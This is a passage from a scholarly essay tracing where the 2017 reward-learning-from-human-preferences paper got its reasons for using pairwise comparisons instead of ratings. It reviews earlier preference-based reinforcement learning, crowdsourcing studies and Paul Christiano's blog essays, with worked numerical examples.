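With 10 items, 200 ratings and a standard deviation of 2, this is 10 × 4 / 200, or 0.2. For comparisons, Shah and colleagues prove that the error also shrinks in proportion to $d/n$ once there are enough of them, but with a multiplier that depends on how noisy the comparisons are. Collecting more labels of both kinds therefore doesn't change which method is better. Comparisons are better only if they are sufficiently less noisy than ratings. The theorem doesn't establish how much less noisy they must be, because the highest and lowest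 values it allows for the multiplier differ by a factor of at least 400,000.

In one of their own tasks, ratings did about as well as comparisons. They repeatedly drew five workers who had counted spelling mistakes and five who had compared paragraphs, and estimated the true counts from each group. After scaling, the average squared error was 0.350 from the ratings and 0.358 from the comparisons. For city distances, the errors were 0.330 and 0.168. Comparisons gave the better ordering in both tasks, so their advantage depended partly on whether the researcher wanted an order or a set of values. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) has since described a setting in which a mixture of the two methods does better than either alone.

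The studies available by 2017 gave good reason to expect comparisons to be faster and more consistent, but less reason to expect them to produce a better reward model. None of the studies used clips of a moving robot or a video game, so it was also uncertain whether their results would apply to such clips.

### Why the same conclusion can have separate sources

The claim in the 2017 paper matches the published findings well and has a similar qualification. The preprint describes comparisons as easier only in "some domains", and Shah and colleagues found that the gap varied between tasks. But the match is weak evidence that the claim came from those findings, because a team that tried both kinds of question would probably have reached the same conclusion. Stronger findings make this more likely. If rating puts 46% of city distances in the wrong order and comparing only 17%, a handful of researchers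 who tried both would probably notice without having read the studies.

Translation and search researchers, who both worked on evaluating computer output, seem to have found independently that judges do better with comparisons than with scores. Callison-Burch and colleagues turned to ranking because their judges had trouble with scores. Less than a year later, Carterette and colleagues published a test on web pages, which they believed was the first to compare how assessors perform at the two kinds of judgment. They cite no translation research. The 2017 team could also have found this on its own.

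A citation or the authors' testimony would help show whether the claim came from reading or experience, but in the 2017 paper the team says only that it "found" people to be more consistent when comparing. The word "consistent" is vague, which fits experience slightly better than reading. Carterette and colleagues measured agreement between assessors, Callison-Burch and colleagues also measured whether judges gave the same answer twice, and Shah and colleagues mostly counted errors against known answers. Someone who took the claim from one of these papers would have had a definite meaning for the word. Still, authors often compress what they have read, so one vague adjective is weak evidence.

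Shah and colleagues also advise anyone choosing between the methods to collect a few answers of each kind on items with known values and check how noisy the answers are. The 2017 team knew the true reward for most of its tasks, and its remark about consistency could have come from such a trial. But a trial would not show that the team knew of this advice, because people who have never heard of it also run small tests before paying for thousands of labels.

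### Looking for traces in the design

If the 2017 team borrowed from this research, it might still show in a detail they probably would not have chosen without knowing it. The "tie" and "can't tell" options are the obvious candidates.

The "tie" option does not identify a particular source, because earlier researchers disagreed about whether to allow ties. Callison-Burch and colleagues allowed them. Carterette and colleagues left them out so that assessors could not avoid hard decisions, and Shah and colleagues also made workers choose. The 2017 tasks provide a simpler reason for the option. In Atari games where points are rare, two short clips often both earn nothing, and the program that supplied synthetic labels then labeled them equal. The contractors' guide for the pendulum task also says to expect many ties, because in many clips the pendulum has already fallen over.

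"Can't tell" also has a practical origin. According to the guide, the pendulum will sometimes be off the side of the screen, where nobody can judge it. The nearest equivalent in *Here or There* is the "Bad" button, which assessors could use for spam, irrelevant pages and pages that had not loaded. That button removed a single page from all later comparisons, whereas "can't tell" removes only the pair on the screen. The contractors' instructions do ask them to use "can't tell" as little as possible, which reflects the same worry about people avoiding hard decisions, but anyone who pays for answers would have that worry.

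*Ratings are Overrated!* illustrates a questionnaire with four possible answers, and the 2017 interface also has four. The matching number alone is weak evidence of influence, because a designer who starts with "left" and "right" and then adds options for equal clips and confused viewers would arrive at four independently.

The rest of the instructions are specific to the robots and games, such as the advice to treat an agent already dead as playing at an average level. None of them match the guidelines that Carterette and colleagues gave their assessors, which covered topics like trust in a website and the likely intent of a query.

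The closest resemblance is in the mathematics of mistakes. Chen and colleagues give each worker a quality $\eta$, the probability that the worker's answer agrees with the true preference. If $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first item is better, the probability that this worker chooses it is

$$\eta P + (1-\eta)(1-P).$$

The 2017 paper assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes the probability $0.9P + 0.05$. Setting $\eta = 0.95$ in the formula by Chen and colleagues gives $0.95P + 0.05(1-P)$, which is also $0.9P + 0.05$. They match because someone who guesses on 10% of pairs gets half of those wrong, or 5% of all pairs.

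This match is real, but it is a weak sign of borrowing. Chen and colleagues estimate a separate $\eta$ for each worker to find careless and malicious ones. The 2017 team used one fixed value for everybody, on the grounds that people make some errors however obvious the right answer is. That idea leads directly to the formula, and a researcher could have it without having read about crowdsourcing.

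The 2017 paper also lacks other features of the crowdsourcing studies. It reports no repeated items for checking whether contractors agreed with themselves, which Callison-Burch and colleagues had used, and no estimate of each contractor's reliability. Its authors suspect that contractors were inconsistent with each other, which is the problem Chen and colleagues address, but the paper refers only to possible improvements in outsourcing labels.

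The two literatures also overlap in how to choose which pairs to show. Chen and colleagues had published a method for picking the pair and the worker expected to provide the most information. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a cruder rule and wrote that it would be better to choose pairs by the expected value of the information. This was a natural place to cite the crowdsourcing work, but they instead cited reinforcement learning papers, crediting Christian Daniel and his co-authors for a similar rule, and Akrour's group and David Krueger and his co-authors for the better one.

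## The case that earlier preference-based reinforcement learning was the source

The 2017 paper supports this explanation. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the approach of Akrour's group and that their way of collecting feedback follows Wilson's, but they don't credit any study of human judgment in the same way.

"Follows" could mean that the team started from those papers, or only that it noticed the resemblance when writing up its own method. Either way, both groups had published agents that learned from comparisons by 2012, so the format already existed in 2017.

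Where the comparison format came from is a separate question from why it was used. Whether the 2017 paper drew indirectly on evidence about human judgment depends on what reasons earlier researchers gave for using comparisons, what they cited in support, and whether they had observed real people making comparisons.

### Akrour's group and the robot swarm

Akrour's work began with swarm robotics, in which many small, cheap and somewhat unreliable robots work together. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train such robots without a simulator. The computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences between them make the simulation inaccurate.

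A human expert can't demonstrate the behaviour either, because nobody can act out the part of one robot in a swarm. Usually people know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do. Akrour and colleagues compare this to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony gets its job done. The expert can, however, watch two attempts and say which was better.

Their method repeats four steps. The robot first runs a policy (a rule that turns sensor readings into movements) for a fixed time. The expert then ranks this run against the earlier ones. Next, the software fits a function that scores runs consistently with the expert's ranking. Finally, the robot tries many new policies without the expert, and the software picks one to demonstrate next, favouring policies that score well and behave differently from those the expert has already seen.

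The scoring function works on a summary of each run. The software groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into recurring situations and records the share of time, $\mu_i$, that the robot spent in situation $i$. The score is a weighted sum of these shares:

$$J(\mu) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i.$$

Training finds the smallest weights that put every preferred run at least one point ahead of the run it beat, but it allows exceptions and penalizes them. Suppose there are two situations, "near a wall" and "in the open". Run A spent 70% of its time near a wall and 30% in the open, run B spent 20% and 80%, and the expert prefers B. Weights of −1 for the wall and +1 for the open give A a score of −0.4 and B a score of 0.6, so B leads by the required one point. A new policy that spends 90% of its time in the open then scores 0.8, so the software can select it before the expert has seen it.

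The 2017 paper has essentially the same plan, except that its reward model is a neural network that scores each step, while Akrour's function scores a whole run.

The expert in these experiments was a simple program. In one task, a robot had to cross a maze, and the program preferred whichever robot came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Differences below 50 units of distance or 50 time steps counted as ties. Averaged over 41 repetitions, the robot reached the goal after demonstrating 39 policies, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's preferences directly, without a learned scoring function. In another task, two robots had to explore an arena together, and the program counted the tiles they explored while close to each other. The learned function made that search about ten times faster.

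These figures show that a learned scoring function saves the expert work. They don't show whether the expert should rank or rate, because nobody tried ratings. They also don't show that a person could have done the ranking, because a program did it. By the 39th demonstration, the program had in effect ordered 741 pairs of runs and kept all of them in memory.

Akrour and colleagues justify the method on grounds of feasibility. They write that the expert only needs to know whether one behaviour comes closer to the goal than another, not how to solve the task. They cite a paper by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, which presents an algorithm for learning from imperfect demonstrations. Judging by the titles, none of their 29 references appears to be a study of how people compare or rate things.

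### "Allegedly less demanding"

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the first of the two papers that the 2017 team credits for its basic approach, calls preference learning "allegedly less demanding for the expert" than inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from demonstrations. The same sentence cites two papers as examples of preference learning in use, the same researchers' *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) and one by Weiwei Cheng and his co-authors. But the 2011 paper does not measure anyone's effort.

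The word "allegedly" suggests that Akrour's group was repeating a claim it did not want to vouch for. The claim also compares ranking with demonstrating, which makes it different from the one the 2017 team later made. A person who finds a behaviour hard to demonstrate might find it just as easy to rate one attempt as to compare two.

*APRIL* cites an article on human psychology, "A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness", by O'Regan and Noë. The article inspired the paper's method of describing a robot's run by its sensor and motor readings, which has nothing to do with the labels. Akrour and colleagues support only one observation about human comparisons with a reference, and it is unfavourable. They write in a footnote that the expert's preferences are likely to be noisy, and cite a paper by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier about choosing which items to recommend to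 a user.

The 2012 method introduced a new way of choosing the next run to show the expert. The expert now compared each new run only with the best one so far, and the software tried to choose runs that would make these comparisons useful. For each weighting $w$ that fit the expert's answers so far, it took the higher of the new run's score and the current best run's score, then averaged the results. Suppose two weightings are equally plausible and the current best run scores 5 under both. A cautious new run that scores 6 under both has a value of 6. A risky one that scores 8 under the first weighting and 2 under the second has a value of 6.5, the average of 8 and 5, because the expert can keep the old run if the new one is worse. The software therefore shows the risky run, although its plain average is only 5.

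Akrour and colleagues tested this on two standard problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for simulated cancer patients. They again used a program in place of the expert, which they say made the experiments reproducible. For the patients, the program selected the treatment with the lowest total of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months. In both problems, about 15 comparisons were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, even though that method had the advantage of an expert's demonstration to start from.

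Christiano and colleagues describe the 2012 and 2014 papers as relying on hand-coded features. That fits parts of the 2014 work, but in *APRIL* the software found the recurring situations by itself, and Akrour's group stressed that this required no knowledge of the task. This small error suggests that the 2017 paper credits the earlier work for a general plan, and that Christiano's team had not rebuilt Akrour's system in detail.

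### A model of a user who makes mistakes

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) comes closest of the predecessors to discussing consistency. It no longer assumes a reliable expert. The paper says that the user may see all the demonstrations as equally useless early in training, when they are all poor, and may easily pick the wrong one late in training, when they are all good. It adds that a user who sees little progress may become discouraged and answer less carefully, which slows progress further.

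For the errors late in training, they cite R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book on choice and take from it the rule that people confuse two options more often when the options are closer in quality. They cite no source for the discouraged user.

They turn this into a formula. Let $z$ be the true difference in value between two demonstrations, as the user would see it with perfect judgment, and let $\delta$ measure how error-prone the user is. The probability that the user prefers the first demonstration is

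$$P = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z < -\delta,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\delta+z}{2\delta} & \text{if } -\delta \le z \le \delta,\\[6pt] 1 & \text{if } z > \delta. \end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 1$, the user picks the better demonstration 75% of the time when the true difference is 0.5, and always when it is 2. A less competent user, with $\delta = 4$, would get the second pair wrong 25% of the time. Because $\delta$ is unknown, the software treats every value up to some limit as equally likely. If the limit is 1, a difference of 0.5 gives a 92% chance of a correct answer. The software also allows $\delta$ to change from one answer to the next, because with a fixed value a single large mistake could permanently rule out the correct scoring function.

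In Akrour's formula, people make no errors once the difference between the two options is large enough, so the 2017 team did not take its constant error rate from that formula.

The 2017 preprint's choice formula is a better candidate for something borrowed. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues mention two usual ways to model a noisy preference before presenting their own formula. One is "the Luce-Shepard model", for which they cite Luce's book and Roger Shepard's 1957 article. An apparent earlier draft of the 2017 preprint also credits its choice formula to Luce and Shepard, not to Bradley and Terry. A member of the team could have picked up the names from *Programming by Feedback*, which the team certainly knew. But nobody simply copied the references, since the 2017 list gives a 2005 reprint of Luce's book. The two names also often appear together in accounts of the formula,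 so the team could have found them elsewhere. Even if the names did come from *Programming by Feedback*, the team borrowed a way to fit comparisons and not a reason to collect them.

Most of the users in the 2014 experiments were again programs, this time ones that made mistakes. Akrour and colleagues varied how error-prone the simulated user was and how error-prone the software assumed it to be. To their surprise, the simulated user made more mistakes when the software underestimated its competence. The software then learned more slowly, so it kept showing poor demonstrations, which were harder to tell apart. If people behave the same way, the consistency of their comparisons depends partly on which pairs they see, and a single figure for their consistency would mean little.

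One experiment used a real humanoid robot, the Nao, which had to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. On average over five runs, it needed ten comparisons when there were 13 possible states and 24 when there were 20. Akrour and colleagues conclude that a user can teach simple behaviours within minutes, but they do not say who compared the robot's movements. If a person did, this would be the group's only experiment from 2011 to 2014 with human labels. Nobody rated the movements, so even then the experiment would not test comparisons against scores.

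The 2014 paper also orders several methods by how much they demand of the expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning demands the most, because someone has to attach a reward to every state. Inverse reinforcement learning requires a demonstration, and a method by Ashesh Jain and his co-authors asks the expert to correct the agent's attempts. Ranking two demonstrations demands the least. The list doesn't include having a person watch a finished attempt and give it a mark out of ten. The 2017 team says it rejected this alternative, and Akrour's group doesn't seem to have considered it.

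### Chess annotations and the price of a death

A second group, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, had the same idea at the same time. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) appeared in the same conference proceedings as *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. They wanted to widen the kinds of feedback an agent can learn from, since numerical rewards are not naturally available in many applications. They published a longer version as a journal article the following year.

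Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) argue in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* that the numbers in a reward function are often arbitrary. For example, a corner in football is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but nobody can say by how much. They also cite earlier research on cancer treatment in which the designers gave a patient's death a reward of −60.

The exact value assigned to death matters because the agent trades it off against everything else. Suppose a stronger dose adds 0.8 to the reward by shrinking the tumour but raises the risk of death by one percentage point. If a death counts as −60, the extra risk lowers the expected reward by 0.6, so the agent gives the stronger dose. If it counts as −100, the extra risk lowers the expected reward by 1, so the agent does not. A doctor might be sure that survival is better than death but have no view on which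 number is right.

Their other main example is chess. Published games often carry comments in standard symbols, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and another set of symbols rates positions. These ratings rank positions without giving the percentage of games White would win from them. A position in which White "has the upper hand" is clearly preferable to one in which White is merely "better", and a program could learn from that.

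These symbols are ratings, however, because the annotator attaches each one to a single move or position. They become comparisons only when the software pairs two positions with different symbols. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue against requiring exact numbers, and a coarse rating scale avoids them just as well as comparisons do. They do not ask whether two annotators would give a position the same symbol, or whether one annotator would give it the same symbol twice. The consistency reason concerns this kind of inconsistency, and chess annotations would have been a good place to look for it.

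Two of their sentences do concern how hard the feedback is to get, but neither has a citation. They write that preferences are "more natural and less difficult to acquire in many applications" than numerical feedback, and later that pairwise preferences are "much easier to elicit" than examples of the single best action. The first sentence is the closest match in any of these papers to the 2017 preprint's remark that comparisons were easier for people "in some domains", and it has a similar qualification.

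They also offer a version of the fitting reason, saying that comparisons have several advantages "from a learning point of view". They support this with an experiment in which the agent learned a better policy from information about its second-best and worse actions than from the best action alone. They cite no evidence about people for this argument, which doesn't depend on any.

Fürnkranz and colleagues say in their conclusion that their cancer experiment demonstrated that comparing two actions is often more feasible than evaluating one action numerically. A program made the comparisons using simulated patients, so the experiment did not test doctors' judgment. Each patient received one of four doses each month for six months. For each pair of doses, the program simulated ten pairs of treatment histories. It ranked a history in which the patient survived above one in which the patient died.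 If both patients survived, it ranked one history higher only if it was better on both tumour size and toxicity, and otherwise left the pair unranked. In a test on 200 new simulated patients, the learned treatment had a lower death rate than any fixed dose or a random one.

The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn from comparisons without anybody deciding how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth, which is an advantage when two goals conflict. It provides no evidence about how much time or effort people need to make comparisons, or how reliably they make them.

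### Wilson's short clips

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) has the question format closest to that of the deep reward-learning papers. Their agent shows an expert short runs of two policies that start from the same state, and the expert says which run is better. In the abstract, they state the goal of finding the policy the expert has in mind with as few questions as possible, but they do not explain why the questions should be comparisons.

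*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* reports results on four benchmark problems, using synthetic answers drawn from a statistical model. The model assumes that the expert has a target policy and prefers whichever run is closer to it. Because the answers necessarily fit the model, the experiments could not have revealed any difficulty that people have with comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) makes a milder version of this point, saying it was unclear whether the method would work with real human feedback.

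Wilson's two runs begin from the same state, which requires a system that can return to any state on demand. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues did not assume this, so their two clips usually begin from different states. A robot may already be running when the first clip starts and be lying on its back when the second does. Someone who prefers the first clip may be rewarding the better starting position rather than the better behaviour. The team acknowledged that this makes comparisons harder to interpret. It could not have learned from Wilson's experiments how people would cope with different starting states, and had to find out with its own contractors.

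*Programming by Feedback* had already compared Wilson's short runs with Akrour's long ones. Akrour and colleagues conceded that long runs make ranking errors more likely and that short ones reduce the burden on the expert. They kept the long runs because short ones seemed to require knowing in advance which starting states were worth inspecting. They also reported that their method needed fewer comparisons than Wilson's. It took two on average to balance a pole, compared with about 15 for Wilson's, and 15 to ride a simulated bicycle, compared with about 20.

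So by 2014, *Programming by Feedback* had discussed the choice that the 2017 team faced between whole runs and short clips. The team took Akrour's general plan and Wilson's short clips, and avoided the problem of starting states by cutting the clips from whatever the agent was already doing. Anyone who had read the 2014 paper could have arrived at this combination. Its discussion contains no argument for comparing clips over scoring them, because Akrour's and Wilson's groups both already used comparisons.

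The remaining papers on preferences add little. *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Christian Wirth and his co-authors, presents the approach as a way to avoid writing a reward function by hand. It cites *APRIL* and Wilson's paper as examples of methods that need only pairwise preferences, not as evidence about people. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues also cites a 2013 survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz, from a workshop subtitled "Beyond Numeric Rewards", and a 2012 paper by Hiroaki Sugiyama, Toyomi Meguro and Yasuhiro Minami on controlling a dialogue system. It mentions each of these three papers once, in the same list, and credits none of them with any part of the method.

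### The predecessors that used ratings

The 2017 team cites methods that learned from ratings or scores as well as methods that learned from comparisons. The former include TAMER, El Asri's score-based method and the work of Christian Daniel's group.

Akrour and colleagues describe Knox's aim with TAMER as the same as that of Fürnkranz's group, which was to free reinforcement learning from numerical rewards specified in advance. People in the field could therefore see ratings and comparisons as two answers to the same problem. A reader who accepted all of Fürnkranz's objections to assigning a number to a death could have collected either.

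In TAMER, the trainer reacts while the agent is acting. Because people take a moment to react, the software has to work out which of the last few actions a response refers to. Asking about a finished clip removes this difficulty equally well whether the person scores the clip or compares it with another, so the difficulty is a reason to use clips but not to prefer comparisons over scores.

Ratings also had more support than comparisons from experiments with real people, at least in simple tasks. Christiano and colleagues name Knox's work with ratings among the experiments in which real people had trained agents. The comparison methods they took as models had mostly learned from programs rather than people. This counts against the idea that the 2017 team chose comparisons because earlier researchers had shown that people handle them well.

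The 2017 team credited Daniel's group for the rule for choosing questions, but applied it to comparisons, whereas Daniel's method used ratings. A reward model, an agent that trains on it and a rule for choosing the next question all work with either kind of label, and TAMER had already combined a learned reward function with ratings. The team could therefore have copied the general plan from earlier work without using comparisons, and its reference list included at least one respectable alternative.

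### What the 2017 team could have inherited

The table sets out the reasons that the main predecessors gave, with the 2017 paper for comparison.

| Paper | Reason for using comparisons | Support cited for that reason | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Feasibility: the expert can judge attempts but not demonstrate the task | An algorithm for learning from imperfect demonstrations | A program |
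| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Feasibility, and "allegedly" less effort than demonstrating | None for the claim about effort | A program |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Feasibility: comparing demands less expertise than other methods | None | Programs; not stated for the Nao robot |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Numerical rewards are arbitrary; ease; fitting | An earlier reward of −60 for a death; an experiment for fitting; none for ease | Programs |
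| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | The abstract states only the aim of asking few questions | None in the abstract | The paper's own statistical model |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Consistency, and ease in some domains | None | Contractors, the authors and a program |

Two of the reasons in the 2017 preprint have clear precedents. The feasibility reason is the main argument of Akrour's group, and the examples are similar. Akrour and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that a teacher and a robot usually don't have the same joints to move, and Christiano and colleagues gave the example in 2017 of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. The similarity doesn't prove borrowing, since anybody who tries to demonstrate a task for such a robot runs into the problem. As for the ease reason, Fürnkranz's group had already made the uncited remark that preferences are easier to acquire.

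The consistency reason has no such precedent. Akrour's group wrote more about unreliable answers than anyone else in this literature, but it treated them as a weakness of comparisons that the software had to correct, and never suggested that scores would be worse. Fürnkranz's group objected to numbers because they are arbitrary, which would be true even if an expert scored consistently.

A team could therefore have taken the general plan from Akrour and the short clips from Wilson without learning from these papers that people's judgments are steadier when they compare. The case for indirect influence is also weaker because none of these researchers says that evidence about human judgment led them to comparisons. Such evidence could still have reached them through the tools and methods they borrowed. *APRIL*, for instance, draws on Eric Brochu's work on helping people find the image they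 want, and uses ranking software that came out of research on web search.

Earlier preference-based reinforcement learning explains why Christiano and colleagues used comparisons in 2017 better than it explains the reason they gave. If they had simply been continuing an established practice, the obvious justification would have been to cite that practice, and they already had the references. Instead, their main stated motivation was something they had found about asking people for scores. They could not have found this in the earlier comparison experiments, because none of those had asked a person for a score.

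## The case that the authors reached comparisons on their own

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, had already argued for comparisons in a blog essay called *Optimizing with comparisons*. He writes that rating an action feels very hard and comparing two feels much easier. He proposes training an AI system on predictions of which of two outputs a person would prefer. Akrour's group had published a similar procedure, but Christiano also gives the consistency reason, which the earlier papers did not give.

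### When Christiano wrote the essay

The copy of the essay on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, has no publication date, and its wording is the best indirect evidence of when it was written. Christiano describes the method as something "we could already implement" and says that learning from comparisons "sounds significantly more promising" than learning from scores. Christiano and colleagues submitted their paper on June 12, 2017. After that he had results to report, and he would hardly have left them out of an essay where he calls this use of comparisons the most important one.

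The blog's history also suggests an earlier date. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, Christiano lists the essay among his posts and says that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, supported the blog with a grant. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, describes a $50,000 grant that Christiano received as a PhD student at Berkeley, which is probably the same one. The list also includes "Reward engineering", and somebody created an Arbital page with that title, *Reward engineering* (2016), on January 24, 2016. If the other posts reached Arbital at about the same time, the essay dates from early 2016 or before. The month is uncertain, but the essay almost certainly came before the paper.

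### Why ratings seemed hard to give

Christiano starts from a system that chooses actions its user would approve of. To train it, someone has to state how much they approve of an action $a$, for example as a rating $V(a)$ between 0 and 1. In *Optimizing with comparisons* he imagines being that person and finds that he often has no absolute sense of how good an action is. His rating would depend on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. A robot's first wobbly step might deserve 0.8 on the first day of training and 0.2 a month later, when the robot can run. Someone comparing two attempts can judge which is better without deciding what to expect of the robot.

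Christiano then considers whether a careful rater could spread scores over the whole scale, so that any two importantly different actions get clearly different scores. The ratings have to be sensitive to small differences, because otherwise the system gains nothing by making small improvements. They also have to be extremely consistent, because a small difference in score means nothing if the rater's standard has moved between ratings. He sees a tension between these requirements. A rater who uses only "good" and "bad" can easily be consistent but misses small improvements, while one who scores to two decimal places can record them but will struggle to give the same action the same score twice.

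Even if the ratings are right on average, random errors in them cause trouble. Suppose two actions are truly worth 0.50 and 0.52, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error in the difference between the ratings then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.071,$$

and the ratings put the two actions in the wrong order about 39% of the time. If the actions were worth 0.50 and 0.70, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The noise therefore does most damage to small improvements, which make up much of what a system learns from in training.

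Christiano concludes that direct comparisons avoid this unnecessary noise. That doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone, because people also make mistakes when they compare. The argument works only if people judge more accurately when they see both options together. The experiments by Shah and colleagues would have supplied evidence for this, but Christiano doesn't mention them.

Christiano considers two other ways to make ratings work. In the first, an evaluator with unlimited time lists every possible action and works out what the system is capable of before giving a score. He accepts this in principle but says it won't work for real evaluators. The second comes from his own earlier proposals, in which a critic reviews each action and can suggest a better one, and the user adjusts the rating according to how good the suggestion is. He calls the comparison method a "simpler and cleaner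 version" of this scheme. By his account, the method grew out of his earlier ideas about supervising AI systems, and he doesn't present it as an adaptation of Akrour's or Wilson's work.

### The support Christiano gives

The evidence in *Optimizing with comparisons* is introspection. Christiano reports what rating feels like when "putting myself in the shoes of the rater", and says he has felt the same about many other proposals for controlling AI. He doesn't describe any test with raters or name any study of them.

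The only outside work Christiano names is a 2004 paper by Abbeel and Ng, in a technical remark about training a system to imitate people. He also refers readers to other discussions, once with the words "as discussed here", but the subject each time is a training method rather than how well people judge. One of those discussions could mention earlier preference-based reinforcement learning, so the wording is better evidence that his reason for using comparisons came from introspection than that he invented the method without help.

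Christiano also disagrees with the closest earlier paper, *Programming by Feedback*, about how useful comparisons are early in training. He expects them to be especially useful then, because all the outputs are bad. A rater would score nearly all of them close to 0, which would give the system very little information, but could still say which of two bad outputs was less bad. Akrour's group had warned in *Programming by Feedback* that a user may find all the early demonstrations equally useless and be unable to choose. Christiano doesn't answer this warning. He may not have read the paper when he wrote the essay, or he may have read it and thought the problem minor.

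### What happens when preferences run in a circle

Christiano represents a comparison with a function $C(a,a')$, which gives a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means the first action is better, and a larger positive number means it is better by more. Swapping the actions reverses the sign, so $C(a,a') = -C(a',a)$. He suggests that it may be easiest for people to answer only −1 or 1, or perhaps −1, 0 or 1.

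A system can learn from $C$ without anybody scoring an action. The system produces two actions independently, and training adjusts it so that the first would do better against the second, while treating the second as fixed. Adjusting for both at once would achieve nothing, because whatever one action gains the other loses, so the average of $C$ over two actions from the same system is always zero.

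If a person's preferences fit a single scale, this process favours the action at the top, but there is no top action if the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a paper on training language models from preferences, cites work by the psychologist Amos Tversky on how such cycles commonly arise when people combine several goals into one judgment. For example, a user might judge some chatbot replies mainly on length and others mainly on tone.

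Christiano treats $C$ as the payoff in a zero-sum game. Two players each choose an action, the first player receives $C(a,a')$, and the second loses the same amount. The minimax solution is the strategy that makes a player's worst possible result as good as it can be. That strategy may be a mixture, in which the player chooses among several actions with fixed probabilities.

Suppose a chatbot can give a short, a thorough or a friendly reply. The user prefers short to thorough by 0.2, thorough to friendly by 0.6, and friendly to short by 0.4. The minimax solution is to give the short reply half the time, the thorough one a third of the time and the friendly one a sixth of the time. Against an opponent who always gives the short reply, the average payoff is

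$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-0.2)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.4)=0.$$

The payoff against the other two replies is also zero, so no opponent can beat the mixture on average. Always giving the short reply would lose 0.4 to an opponent who always gives the friendly one. If the user's answers recorded only which reply was better, not by how much, the solution would give each reply a third of the time. Christiano is content with such a mixture in *Optimizing with comparisons*, because no other option reliably does better than any option in it. He claims only that training will reach the solution if it converges.

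Christiano calls this "an easy answer" and names no source for it. But *Back to Blackwell* traces the idea to social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their preferences, and cites Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984). Christiano may have worked it out himself, since it follows quickly from standard game theory, or he may have come across it and forgotten where. Either way, a point he presents as his own reasoning may have been in print for decades. The same could be true of his point about ratings.

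### How close the essay comes to the 2017 design

Christiano spends two sentences on the application he considers most important. The system would learn to predict which of two outputs a person prefers, and an actor would then train on those predictions. The 2017 paper has the same central idea, but the details differ.

| | *Optimizing with comparisons* | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
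| What people compare | Two actions or outputs | Two clips of one or two seconds |
| Possible answers | A number from −1 to 1, or perhaps only −1, 0 and 1 | Left, right, "tie" or "can't tell" |
| What the system learns | To predict which of two outputs a person prefers | To score each step of a clip |
| Circular preferences | A mixture of options | No set of scores can reproduce them |
| Reason for comparing | Ratings are hard to keep both sensitive and consistent | People found it easier to be consistent when comparing |

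The most important difference is that the essay's predictor looks at two outputs together, so it can represent circular preferences, while the 2017 reward model scores each clip separately. If a user's choices among three options are circular and every pair comes up equally often, the reward model fits them best by giving all three the same score, which leaves the agent no reason to prefer any of them. The 2017 team therefore left out the part of the essay that Christiano treated in the most mathematical detail. In this respect their design is closer to Akrour's, which also scored each run separately.

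The essay also doesn't mention taking short clips from an agent's experience or using the Bradley–Terry formula. It does allow an answer of 0, like the contractors' "tie" button, but a tie option is too obvious to be much evidence of influence.

The essay and the 2017 paper are more alike in their stated reasons than in their designs. The paper's "main motivation" sentence contrasts consistent comparisons with consistent absolute scores, and Christiano had made the same contrast in the essay. The essay also suggests what the paper may have meant by "consistent". In the essay, ratings are consistent if scores given to different actions can be compared on one scale, which is different from two people agreeing on a score. If the paper uses the word in the same way, the team had noticed that its scores for different clips couldn't be compared on one scale, and may never have checked whether two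 labellers gave the same score.

None of the paper's 45 references is to the essay, though the paper's first-listed author obviously knew of it. If the essay influenced the design, the reference list omits a direct influence. This is one more reason not to infer much from the absence of studies of human judgment from the list.

### An earlier version of the argument

Christiano had been thinking about comparisons in a different context since at least 2013. In *Estimates vs. Head to head comparisons* (Christiano, 2013), he discusses how to choose between two ways of doing good. He uses a story about two people, Alice and Bob, to explain what is wrong with the obvious method, which is to estimate the value of each option and pick the higher. He had been inclined to favour that method himself.

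Alice and Bob each estimate the value of a different carbon-reduction project by estimating how many tonnes it saves and multiplying by the benefit per tonne. Suppose they correctly estimate that Alice's project saves 110 tonnes and Bob's saves 100, but Alice puts the benefit at 0.8 per tonne and Bob puts it at 1. Alice's project then scores 88 and Bob's scores 100, so they choose the worse one. If they had compared the tonnes directly, they would have chosen correctly, because the uncertain benefit per tonne is the same for both projects and cannot affect which is better.

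This is an early form of the argument about noise in *Optimizing with comparisons*, and it is more precise about how comparing helps. Looking at two options together removes any error that would affect both, but not errors that affect only one, such as a mistake in counting Alice's tonnes.

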